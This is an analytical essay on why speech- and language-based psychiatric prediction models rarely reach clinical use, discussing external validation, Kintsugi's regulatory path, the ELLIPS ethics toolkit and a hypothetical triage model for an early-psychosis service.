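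In *Speech disturbances in schizophrenia*, Parola, Lin and colleagues (2023) calculated 14 published measures of coherence for 187 people with schizophrenia and 200 controls, who had described the animated triangles in Danish, German or Chinese. Only second-order coherence, which compares each piece of speech with the one two places after it, differed between patients and controls in the same way across all the samples. On some of the other measures, German and Chinese patients were less coherent than their controls, while Danish patients were more coherent. A model that had learned from German transcripts to treat low coherence as a sign of illness would do worse than chance on the Danish ones, to the extent that it relied on these measures.

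Later work with larger neural networks has had mixed results. Callyope's speech model reportedly held up in new languages, while the models in Dong and colleagues' benchmark did noticeably worse. Mandal and colleagues cite a Malaysian study in which language models' success at detecting depression also varied between dialects of Malay, but the study had 53 participants, 11 of them depressed, so some of that variation must be chance.

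A hospital could avoid the problem by training a model on its own patients, but each hospital would then need its own recordings and reliable diagnoses, which brings back the shortage of data. Each version would also need to be tested separately.

Poor transfer also affects models that don't use speech and models that have a suitable comparison group. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Science, 2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues trained models on trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. The predictions were accurate for patients in the trial that supplied the training data but no better than chance for patients in other trials. Training on several trials together and predicting the one left out did not help. These models involved no healthy volunteers and addressed a question that psychiatrists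 face with every new prescription, so choosing the right patients and the right question is not enough to make a model work elsewhere. The failure of the pooled models also casts doubt on the idea that sharing more data of the same kind would solve the problem.

### How seldom anyone checks

Most psychiatric prediction models are never tested outside the setting where they were developed. Salazar de Pablo, Studerus and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing Precision Psychiatry*, identified 584 studies of prediction models for mental disorders. Only 27 (4.6%) included external validation, and only one considered putting a model into practice. Meehan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, used different criteria and found 308 models. About a fifth had undergone external validation, and only one had been formally assessed for clinical usefulness. Meehan and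 colleagues rated 94.5% of the models at high risk of bias, mostly because of how the data had been analysed.

The searches for these reviews ended in 2019 and 2020, but external validation was still rare in the voice studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed more recently.

The reviews help in judging Rocca and colleagues' claim because they cover psychiatric prediction in general. Meehan and colleagues included only models that predict who will develop a disorder, how it will progress, or how a patient will respond to treatment. Clinicians want to know these things, and most of the models use ordinary clinical information instead of speech, yet the models have gone unused. Some may fail to match clinical needs in another way, such as by predicting an outcome that nobody can act on. But comparing clear-cut cases with healthy controls, Rocca and colleagues' main objection, cannot be why these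 models are unused.

### Kintsugi's voice screen

Kintsugi, a company in Berkeley, California, spent seven years developing software that analysed the sound of a person's voice, but not their words, for signs of depression and anxiety. The company planned to sell it to health services. It would run in the background of video appointments and prompt clinicians to ask more questions.

*Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of the first version. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and owned shares in it. The team recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media, had them answer the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds, and compared the model's output with their scores on the PHQ-9, which is the PHQ-8 plus a question about suicidal thoughts. They trained the model on 10,442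 people and tested it on another 4,456. It had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%, but it gave no result for 920 of the people tested, about a fifth, because its confidence was too low.

Of the roughly 21,500 participants who met the entry criteria, the team rejected the recordings of 6,574 as invalid. The tool was also undecided about some of the rest, so it could classify only a little over half of the eligible people who tried it, though recordings made during an appointment might be better.

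The model found 74% of the women who scored above the cut-off but only 59% of the men. Men made up 27% of the training data, and Mazur and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may learn to associate a masculine voice with not being depressed.

The published positive predictive value was 69%, but just over 45% of the participants scored above the cut-off. Mazur and colleagues cite a national rate of major depressive episodes of 8.6%. Among 1,000 patients with that rate, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 61 of the 86 depressed people and 242 of the others, so only one flag in five would be right. The PHQ-9 itself has a sensitivity and specificity of about 88%, so it would find 76 of the depressed people and raise 110 false alarms. It is also free and takes a few minutes. Kintsugi argued that doctors screen patients in only about 4% of primary care visits, so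 a weaker test that runs automatically could still find more people. That is a fair argument, but it depends on doctors following up on the flags when they don't find time for the questionnaire.

### Did the regulator turn Kintsugi down?

Kintsugi needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell its software for this purpose in the United States. It chose the De Novo route, which is for low-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. The company closed in February 2026 without that permission, and accounts of what happened differ.

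Accounts differ on how far Kintsugi got with the FDA before it closed. Nico, in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about failed start-ups, describes nearly four years of waiting for clearance, which sounds like an application stuck at the agency. Kintsugi wrote in its closing statement that it had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which a reader could take to mean that it had succeeded. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* for The Verge, says that the money ran out while the company was "waiting for its final submission". According to Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), the company never filed an application.

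Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, is almost certainly right. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that Kintsugi's chief executive, Grace Chang, spoke to the committee on 6 November 2025 about an "upcoming" De Novo submission. The company closed about three months later. None of these accounts mentions a refusal, and the FDA could not have refused or delayed an application it had not received.

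The four years went into preparation. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, the slides Chang showed the committee, lists four one-hour meetings with the agency, one a year from 2022 to 2025. The first two dealt partly with "ground truth" (what should count as the correct diagnosis). The third covered the accuracy the device would have to reach, and the fourth its usefulness to clinicians.

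The company also had to run a new trial. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah (2025), the plan was to enrol up to 1,000 English-speaking adults and compare the device with a clinician's structured interview, the SCID. The lower bounds for both sensitivity and specificity had to reach 70%, counting only people for whom the device gave a result. The entry lists no trial results.

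The published version of the model would probably have missed that target. If its errors in predicting the questionnaire result are independent of the questionnaire's errors in detecting depression, its sensitivity for depression is about 66%, because it flags 71.3% of the 88% of depressed people who score above the cut-off and 26.5% of the 12% who score below it. The same calculation gives a specificity of about 68%. A later version may have been better. The company could also raise accuracy by having the device return no result for more patients, and Chang argues in slides that a device with no result for 35% of patients would still be a large gain over current screening.

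Another argument in the slides is that a perfect model would score only about 75% on each measure because clinicians' diagnoses agree so poorly, with a kappa of 0.28. Disagreement does limit any model's score, but the DSM-5 field trials also found a kappa of 0.28 for major depression, using ordinary interviews. The SCID fixes the questions, so clinicians who use it should agree more often, and a perfect model should score above 75%.

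The trial was due to finish on 1 November 2025, during a federal government shutdown in which the FDA could not accept new applications that require a fee (McCarty, 2025, *US federal shutdown bites FDA*). According to Nico, the company had raised $28 million, spent more than $16 million of it on the FDA process, and needed another $1 to $4 million to finish. Chang told Hart that one investor had offered about $50,000 a week in exchange for $1 million in equity. The team preferred to close the company and publish its models.

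### After authorisation

Authorisation might not have saved Kintsugi. Chang complains in slides that American public insurance can take years to pay for a device after the FDA has cleared it, although a billing code for brief behavioural assessments already exists. Innolitics lists companies that failed despite FDA authorisation. Pear Therapeutics had three authorised products for addiction and insomnia, and reported $12.7 million in revenue against $136 million in expenses before it went bankrupt in 2023. Akili, which made a prescription video game for ADHD, earned $114,000 in one quarter and spent $15.3 million in the same period.

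These products were treatments, so they are not evidence about the accuracy of diagnostic models, but a company selling a diagnostic model would face the same difficulty. The FDA mostly looks at controlled studies done before a product is on sale. Insurers want to know whether the product improves results or lowers costs in ordinary care, and a company can hardly collect that evidence before then. Innolitics sells advice on getting through the process, so it has an interest in this account, but the companies' financial figures support the account.

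### An app in more than 80 schools

A product can also reach users with very little evidence. Clarigent Health, founded in 2018 near Cincinnati, Ohio, made an app called Clairity that transcribed counselling sessions and analysed the words for signs of suicide risk. More than 80 schools in the city used it. The Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025) reports that the company appears to have closed early that year, two months after the newspaper published an investigation.

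A 2023 study by the company found that the software could identify signs of poor mental health, but the newspaper found no independent evidence for this. Records from 65 school districts contained no data showing that the app had helped prevent suicides. The county juvenile court tried it for two years and then ended the contract, citing technical problems. The model was also trained on language from a mostly white population, which led some researchers to doubt its accuracy for other young people.

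The missing evidence does not show that the app failed. Suicide is so rare that 80 schools could hardly have detected a change in deaths. They could have recorded how often the app flagged a pupil whom the counsellor had not been worried about, and what happened next, but the newspaper reports no such figures. Clarigent's app was also meant to assess whether a pupil was at risk, which is close to a decision that counsellors make. Its use in schools shows that the obstacles Kintsugi faced do not always prevent adoption, and that an unproven tool can spread for years when no one asks for results.

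### What regulators have authorised

As far as the FDA's public records show, no speech or text model is authorised in the United States to diagnose a psychiatric condition. Moen checked the agency's list of devices that use AI at the end of September 2026 for *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), an article written for the app maker Veisund. None of the 1,614 entries was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. In a second article, *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (2026), Moen found six diagnostic aids for autism on the list and no chatbot authorised to diagnose any mental disorder.

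At the November 2025 meeting, FDA staff gave aids for autism and ADHD as their examples of authorised diagnostic software. The best-known autism aids do not analyse speech. Canvas Dx combines questionnaire answers from a parent, a clinician and someone who has watched home videos of the child, and EarliPoint tracks where a toddler looks. In July 2026 the agency cleared Motivista, but it is a digital treatment for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, not a diagnostic tool.

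Britain has come closer to using such models. Limbic announced in 2023 that its referral chatbot was certified there as a medical device in class IIa, the second lowest of four risk classes, although a clinician still makes the diagnosis.

The American rules for generative AI remain unsettled. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August and asked for comments. Developers complain that the FDA expects a device to stay the same after authorisation, whereas AI models improve with new data. The agency does allow updates under a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes them in advance.

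Regulation cannot explain why most models are unused, however, because few research teams have ever applied for approval. It stops companies that want to claim their software detects an illness. Innolitics and Nico both point out that Kintsugi could have started selling its product much earlier by calling it a wellness tool.

### Which barriers the mismatch makes worse

Clinical mismatch does not explain why Kintsugi closed. A family doctor deciding whether to ask about depression has a yes-or-no question, which suits a two-group model. The planned trial would also have admitted people with other psychiatric conditions. Some mismatch remained, because the trial would have excluded people with a history of stroke, people with speech affected by neurological disease, and heavy smokers, all of whom family doctors see. When a committee member asked Chang how the tool would distinguish conditions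 with similar symptoms, she replied that acoustic markers capture physiological differences between them. The published study could not support this claim because it had not recorded participants' other illnesses. The company ran out of money before anyone could find out whether these problems mattered.

In other cases, mismatch and the other barriers are hard to separate. Researchers compare clear cases with healthy volunteers partly because data are scarce and this design needs the fewest recordings. But the design also makes the data less useful to share. If ten hospitals pooled their recordings, and each had recorded patients with one diagnosis and its own volunteers, a model could learn to tell the diagnoses apart by recognising the hospitals. This may have happened to some extent with the three Danish studies. Federated learning would have the same problem, and it would be harder to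 detect because nobody would see all the recordings together.

Mismatch also makes transfer harder. Because of the spectrum effect, a model developed on healthy controls can perform worse in a nearby clinic, even with the same language and microphone. But mismatch does not explain why Danish and German patients differ in coherence, or why the antipsychotic models failed in new trials.

A poor match to clinical needs affects regulatory approval mostly by making it more expensive. Agencies judge a device on the people and purpose it is meant for, so a team whose only evidence is a comparison with healthy volunteers needs a new trial before it can apply for approval or persuade an insurer. Kintsugi had a reasonable question and still spent more than $16 million without finishing the process. A company with a poorly matched model would have to pay for a redesign as well.

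The lack of testing outside the original study seems to be the most widespread of these barriers. It affects models whether or not their studies included healthy controls, and language-based models as much as those built on ordinary records. For diagnostic models, though, the mismatch with clinical decisions comes first, because there is little point in checking at a second hospital whether a model can still tell patients from healthy volunteers. Researchers could rank the two barriers directly by taking every psychiatric model published in a given year, sorting them by whether they address a decision that clinicians make, and counting how many of each kind reached a trial in routine care within ten years.

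## Designing a model from its clinical use, and why this is an ethical question

Whether a psychiatric model can help anyone depends most on researchers' early choices about whom to record and what to predict. Rocca and colleagues argue that these choices are ethical as well as technical.

### From a technical choice to an ethical one

They start from the claim that early design choices limit what clinicians can later do with a model. For example, a model trained on people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers cannot suggest bipolar disorder. This is hard to dispute, although such a model may still be useful for another purpose, such as screening.

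Rocca and colleagues then claim that researchers have mostly chosen data and targets that were easy to get. The best evidence for this is *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026), a review of 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models, mostly BERT and its relatives, to predict mental health conditions from text. In 73% of the studies the model gave a yes-or-no answer, 87% covered a single condition, and only nine predicted symptoms. Two thirds used posts from social media and forums. Only 17 studies specified that trained clinicians had labelled the data, and as far as the reviewers know, none of the systems is in routine care.

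Social media posts were significantly more common in papers without a medically affiliated author. This fits the claim, but it doesn't show that doctors choose data more responsibly. Both groups may be using the data they can get most easily, which for doctors comes from patients and for computer scientists from sites like Reddit. If so, a clinician improves a team partly by giving it access to better data.

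Rocca and colleagues think that designing models for convenience diverts effort from models that could help patients, and that a badly designed model can lead to the wrong treatment. How much is lost through diverted effort depends on whose time is used. A student who trains a classifier on Reddit posts takes little away from psychiatric care, since the time would probably have gone into some other computing project. The loss is greater when a person with psychosis spends two hours on a speech study, because that time is much scarcer. The harm from wrong predictions is mostly hypothetical while so few models are in use, but the suicide-risk app in Cincinnati's schools shows that a poorly tested tool can spread.

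Choosing what a model predicts is an ethical decision if a choice counts as ethical whenever it foreseeably helps or harms other people. That definition is broad enough to cover minor choices, such as which microphone to use, but the point still matters because ordinary ethical review can miss the choice of what to predict. Hansen and colleagues report that the regional ethics board had approved the original Danish recordings and exempted the new analysis from further review. The exemption was presumably routine, but it meant that no outside body had to consider whether a model that chooses among four groups would be useful to a clinic.

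### Thirty questions

Rocca and colleagues turn the argument into a toolkit called ELLIPS for research on inferring psychiatric conditions with language models. Three of its seven principles come from the Belmont Report, an American statement on research with human subjects, first drafted in 1978: respect for people's autonomy, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. The other four come from Douglas's work on the ethics of science: weighing the consequences of errors, giving credit to the knowledge one builds on, transparency, and social responsibility. Giving credit includes taking account of current psychiatric knowledge, so the weaknesses of diagnostic categories become an ethical matter.

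The toolkit has 30 entries, which apply these principles to six stages of a project. The table paraphrases the questions most relevant to clinical fit, with answers for a typical model that separates people with schizophrenia from healthy volunteers.

| Stage | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target variables | Would the prediction complement a clinician's judgement? | Hardly, because the clinician is not choosing between schizophrenia and health |
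| Training data | Do the data represent the people whom the condition affects? | Only those with one clear diagnosis |
| Model architecture | Can the model explain its predictions and give its confidence? | Sometimes |
| Evaluation | Do the test data indicate how the model would do in practice? | No, because healthy volunteers replace the other patients |
| Model and data availability | Can others check the work without making misuse easy? | Rarely, because the recordings are private |
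| Mode of deployment | How would the prediction enter a clinical decision? | Usually unstated |

Surprisingly, the list's questions about training data cover ethnicity, age, immigration and language, but not comorbidity or competing diagnoses, the problem Rocca and colleagues begin with. A team could answer all of those questions well with a diverse sample of healthy volunteers and patients who each have one clear diagnosis. The paper does recommend elsewhere that training data should resemble what a clinic would collect. No entry covers how well clinicians already make the decision, and without knowing that, nobody can tell whether a model would improve it.

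Rocca and colleagues call ELLIPS a "checklist", in quotation marks. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* uses that word only for an instrument that verifies whether a tool meets specified criteria. ELLIPS has no such criteria. Its questions are open and researchers judge their own answers, so it can prompt a team to think again, but a team cannot fail it.

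### The autism example

Rocca and colleagues illustrate the questions with a thought exercise on research into the language of autism, without building a model. Most studies in this area compare autistic people with people who have no developmental condition. A few predict scores on the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, a standard assessment of social behaviour. Researchers usually justify these targets by the need for earlier and more accurate diagnosis. Rocca and colleagues reply that nobody has produced evidence that earlier diagnosis is beneficial, and that the diagnosis is partly a practical tool that can bring services, identity and recognition.

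The two halves of this reply are in tension. If a diagnosis brings services, getting one sooner is useful, at least where the services are good. The paper's point about clinical work is stronger. A child whose language is delayed may have autism, another developmental condition or several at once, and these call for different kinds of help. Rating the relevant traits is slow, and assessors often disagree. So the paper suggests inferring traits such as anxiety or poor attention from voice, turn-taking and the content of speech, and leaving the clinician to work out what they indicate together.

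An anxiety score is a sensible target and might be more useful than an autism label, but nobody knows yet whether software can produce one accurate enough to use. In the interviews about stressful experiences, the best of five language models was no better at detecting anxiety disorders than answering "no" every time.

White middle-class boys and men are the easiest to recruit because they are more likely than others to have an autism diagnosis and to take part in research. Most studies also record only monolingual speakers, to keep the sample uniform, although many patients speak more than one language. Rocca and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy separately for underrepresented groups and asking clinicians and autistic communities which mistakes harm each group most. This is expensive because it requires large test sets. In a test set of 200 autistic people, with a quarter female and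 a fifth multilingual, only about ten would be multilingual women, too few to measure accuracy reliably for that group.

### Is this more than good research practice?

A statistician could reasonably object that little of this is ethics. Methodologists already tell researchers to recruit the kinds of patients a clinic sees, test the model elsewhere and report calibration. Ignoring that advice is poor science, whatever the researcher's moral views.

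The objection is right about much of ELLIPS, where calling the advice ethical gives another reason to follow it but does not change it. However, some of the questions in ELLIPS have no methodological answer. Statistics can estimate how many people with psychosis a model will miss, but not how many needless assessments are worth making to find one of them. Statistics also cannot settle whether to publish a model that an employer could misuse, or whether to build one that the people concerned do not want.

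Ethical principles also conflict, and ELLIPS has no procedure for handling these conflicts. *Ethical decision-making for AI in mental health* (Putica, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing identifying details from records, which protects privacy but may exclude marginalised groups from the data and so make the model less fair to them. The paper's framework, a synthesis of 83 studies, does not rank the principles either, but it requires a team to name the conflict, negotiate a compromise with those affected and review it later.

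A list based on general research ethics can also miss concerns specific to psychiatry. *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications* includes the therapeutic relationship among the norms that such tools should preserve. A patient who knows that software is scoring her pauses may speak less freely, which would harm both her care and the quality of the recording.

Another objection is that basic research has no duty to produce something useful. A linguist may want to know how psychosis changes grammar, and comparing patients with healthy speakers is a fair way to start. Rocca and colleagues accept such comparisons as an initial proof of concept, and they also ask what a model adds to scientific understanding. The obligation to be useful seems to come from what researchers promise. In Bleuze and colleagues' review, 127 of the 201 papers cited failings of existing care as a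 reason for the work. When researchers justify a model by pointing to overloaded clinics, it is fair to judge the model by what it could do for those clinics. This standard does not apply to researchers who promise only knowledge, provided they told their participants the same thing.

### If the model becomes better than the clinician

Rocca and colleagues want predictions to complement clinicians' judgement. They call replacing that judgement unrealistic and "ethically questionable", because it draws on expert knowledge of the patient's history.

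That reason depends on how good the models are. A language model can also read a patient's history, and GPT-5.1 rated symptoms in filmed interviews about as well as the average clinician in a group of mostly trainees. If a model answered a yes-or-no question correctly for 85% of patients and a clinician did so for 70%, with independent errors, they would disagree about 36% of patients. The model would be right in 71% of those disagreements, so a clinician who always overruled it would make care worse.

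One reply is that somebody has to take responsibility, and one of the ELLIPS questions is whether a prediction would take responsibility away from human judgement. But a clinician who signs off on a result she cannot check takes the blame without much control. A hospital or manufacturer could take responsibility instead, as a laboratory does for a blood test. So the need for responsibility is a reason to name who answers for an error, but it does not by itself require a clinician to make every judgement.

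A better reply is that a model's average performance can hide the patients for whom it fails. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that chatbot responses that suit most users may be dangerous for psychiatric patients, who may interpret them in unusual ways. The paper proposes deploying such systems in reversible stages. Diagnostic models could be introduced the same way. A service might let a model decide one narrow question without a clinician once it had done better than clinicians for every large group of patients, and withdraw it if that changed.

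None of the psychiatric studies described so far shows a model outperforming experienced clinicians on real patients, so models should support clinicians by default. This should not be a permanent rule, because if a model does outperform clinicians, keeping the rule would lead to worse decisions.

### Consent and misuse

Under ELLIPS, patients should learn how a model reaches its predictions, how often it is wrong and what the clinician does with the result. Informed consent is difficult in early psychosis because a person's capacity to decide can change from week to week. Putica and colleagues recommend documenting these changes and setting points at which to review consent. Someone who agreed to be recorded while very unwell could then withdraw consent at a review a month later.

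Agreeing to a recording is also different from agreeing to everything software might infer from it. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) examines language models that read private messages donated by young people. The researchers removed identifying details, restricted access and ran the models locally, but they point out that these safeguards do not settle which inferences anyone should draw. A model might correctly infer something the person never meant to reveal, or attribute to them a state of mind that the messages don't support. A consent form could list the permitted inferences, but that would rule out later uses of the data that nobody had thought of.

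Dual use means applying a model to a purpose its makers did not intend. The example in the autism case is an employer who screens job applicants for a diagnosis. Clinical design gives some protection, because a model trained on clinic referrals would give misleading probabilities for job applicants, whereas a model trained to separate ill people from healthy ones is what such an employer would want. But an employer might use the misleading probabilities anyway. Predicting symptoms instead of a diagnosis does not help, because a score for anxiety is as easy to misuse.

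Restricting access reduces misuse but makes the model harder for outsiders to test. Rocca and colleagues list access on request as one option and warn that it may be possible to reconstruct training data from a published model. Kintsugi released its voice models when it closed, which lets researchers test them but also lets anyone else run them.

### Little sign of uptake

ELLIPS seems to have had little influence since it appeared in October 2024. Bleuze and colleagues do not cite it and say they know of no framework designed to study both bias and clinical usefulness in such models, although ELLIPS covers a good deal of both. *Large language models for the mental health community* proposes another framework and reports finding only one earlier publication on mental health that focused on ethics. Researchers are proposing new frameworks faster than they are testing whether these frameworks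 change what gets built.

One recent project followed much of this advice but missed its main point. For *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 943 transcripts of PSYCHS, a structured interview that clinicians use to detect a high risk of psychosis. Their software divides each transcript into parts covering 15 kinds of symptom, summarises each part and predicts whether the person is at high risk. The researchers worked with clinicians to develop new ways of explaining the predictions, then asked 28 experts to rate explanations for interpretability on a five-point scale. The usual chart of influential words scored 2.2, and a symptom chart with a short written summary scored 4.3. The researchers are also working out consent procedures with patients.

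But the model still separates people at high risk from healthy volunteers. It was about 91% accurate, while labeling every transcript "high risk" would have been about 84% accurate. The experts rated how clear the explanations were, not whether the prediction would help them. Because the model needs an interview transcript, it could save clinicians time on scoring but not on asking questions.

The European project TRUSTING, which works on detecting relapse from speech, instead considers lack of trust the biggest obstacle to real-world use, according to its description on CORDIS, the EU's research database. It plans to meet all the EU's criteria for trustworthy AI. But trust is only worth having in a model that deserves it, and a clinician would be right to distrust one that had never been trained or tested on patients like hers.

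### A design for an early-psychosis service

Suppose an early-psychosis service receives 1,000 referrals a year. Of these people, 200 have psychosis or milder symptoms that indicate a high risk of it, and the other 800 have another condition or none. These figures are invented, but the evidence about models is real, and much of it comes from *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026).

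The service has to decide who gets a full assessment, which can take up to two hours. In this design, a nurse records the first half-hour of the structured interview with everyone referred, and the model uses the transcript to recommend whether to continue. Starting from this decision removes the most basic mismatch between models and clinical needs, because nobody at the service needs to know whether a person has schizophrenia or is healthy. However, the model would suit only services with similar referrals. Clinicians also have to agree on the lowest probability at which they would continue, here 10%.

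The researchers record consecutive referrals, including people with several conditions or a doubtful diagnosis, and check the diagnoses again after a year. This avoids the spectrum effect that comes from studying clear-cut cases and healthy volunteers. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, they need about 140 people who have psychosis or are at high risk, and therefore about 700 referrals. A study with equal numbers of patients and volunteers would need 280 recordings. Some people will refuse to be recorded, probably including many of the most suspicious, so the team has to report how many refused and, as far as it can, what happened to them.

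A model trained on interviews could also learn from the interviewer instead of the patient. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the first half-hour covered about seven kinds of symptom with high-risk participants and 13 with healthy volunteers, who presumably had less to report, so a classifier could separate the groups by how far the interview had got. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) reports that models trained on clinical interviews learn shortcuts from the interviewer's prompts. Recording only referred patients weakens this clue, because most of them have symptoms to report. The team should still train a second model on the nurse's questions alone. If it does nearly as well, the main model may not be learning much from what patients say.

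The model rates each symptom and gives separate probabilities for psychosis, a high-risk state, bipolar disorder, depression, PTSD, drug-induced psychosis, autism and no disorder. Several probabilities can be high at once, except where the diagnostic manual allows only one diagnosis. This avoids assuming that each person has a single diagnosis, and clinicians can use the symptom ratings even when they doubt the diagnostic categories.

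The evidence for symptom ratings is fairly good when somebody has asked about the symptoms. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a model's scores from structured interviews agreed with clinical ratings about as well as human raters agree with each other. Open conversations gave poorer results. Severity scores from the best of Zhu and colleagues' 11 models correlated with the researchers' ratings at about 0.8. That model did best on hearing voices and seeing things, and poorly on the delusion that somebody is in love with the patient.

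That model correctly judged whether someone was at high risk in 80% of interviews. The published figures imply that calling every interview high-risk would be right about 63% of the time, although the share of high-risk participants suggested 78%. The model found 93% of the high-risk cases but correctly cleared only 58% of the others. Two experts examined its 15 worst scoring mistakes and found that in about half of them it had treated an unusual but normal experience, such as mistrust after being hurt, as a symptom. People referred with anxiety or trauma will describe many such experiences, whereas the comparison participants were healthy volunteers. The model could therefore correctly clear a smaller share of people at a real service, which is a reason to train on referrals instead of using it as it is.

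These targets take a lot of clinicians' time. Fully assessing 1,000 people at up to two hours each takes up to 2,000 hours, more than one clinician works in a year. Even then, the rarer diagnoses will have too few examples to train on, so the model should leave them out.

The model can decline to advise when nobody has asked about a symptom or when the answers support opposite conclusions. In the first case it lists the missing questions. Letting it decline removes the forced choice that led language models to settle on one diagnosis too early. Researchers have begun to build uncertainty into speech models. Homan Lab's *Uncertainty modeling of speech* (2025), part of the TRUSTING project, describes one that predicts symptom severity across the psychosis spectrum.

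Suppose the model gives these results:

| | Needs a full assessment | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model advises continuing | 150 | 160 | 310 |
| No answer | 30 | 200 | 230 |
| Model advises stopping | 20 | 440 | 460 |

Among people who get an answer from the model, sensitivity is 88% and specificity is 73%. The other 230 people still need a decision, and the safe one is to assess them. Counting them as positive results gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 55%. Developers can make a model look better by letting it decline to answer more often, so the second pair of figures is the one to report.

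**Testing elsewhere.** The team then stops changing the interview and the model and tests both at another service. Research in this area badly needs such tests. Among studies that follow young people to see who develops a disorder, *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health* found no two independent ones with the same protocol, variables and length of follow-up, and so no replicable findings. Results can also differ between sites that use the same interview. In Zhu and colleagues' study, sensitivity at 58% of the sites differed by more than ten percentage points from that at the largest site, though some of the groups were small.

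Calibration needs checking at each new service. If only 5% of referrals there need a full assessment, instead of 20%, and the signs are otherwise the same, a person whose probability the model puts at 10% has a true probability of about 2%. During the check, the new service must fully assess everyone, including people the model would turn away, to find out whom the model missed. This is the main burden of the check, and it falls on a service that had no part in building the model.

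The next table compares using the model with assessing everybody and with choosing from the referral letters, which here turns away 40% of people. Net benefit weighs the people found against the unnecessary assessments, at the agreed threshold of 10%.

| Policy | Found | Needless full assessments | Net benefit per 1,000 | Hours of interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess everybody | 200 | 800 | 111 | 2,000 |
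| Choose from letters | 165 | 435 | 117 | 1,200 |
| Model, assessing those without an answer | 180 | 360 | 140 | 1,310 |

The model has the highest net benefit, but that figure leaves out the half-hour interview that everyone now has. Compared with the letters, the model finds 15 more people and takes 110 more hours. If the service instead spent those hours on 55 more full assessments of people whom the letters had ruled out, it would find about five more. So the model is worth having here. But if clinicians had to repeat the interview in the full assessment, the model would take 380 more hours than the letters. Spending those hours on ordinary assessments would find about 17 more people, slightly more than the 15 the model adds.

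**The clinician's role.** The clinician sees the symptom ratings, the passages behind them, the probabilities and the questions that nobody asked, and then decides. With only a label, a clinician could do no more than accept or ignore it. Checking the ratings against the transcript takes time, however. When two experts reviewed summaries by Zhu and colleagues' best model, 93% were fully accurate, but 2.7% contained an invented detail that affected the score, usually that an experience had distressed the person. Each summary covers one kind of symptom, so if an interview covers seven and the errors are independent, about one interview in six would contain such a detail.

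For a random sample of patients, clinicians should write down their own judgement before they see the model's prediction. This takes a few minutes each time and gives the service a running comparison of the clinician alone, the model alone and the two together. The service would need this evidence before allowing the model to be used to make any decision without a clinician.
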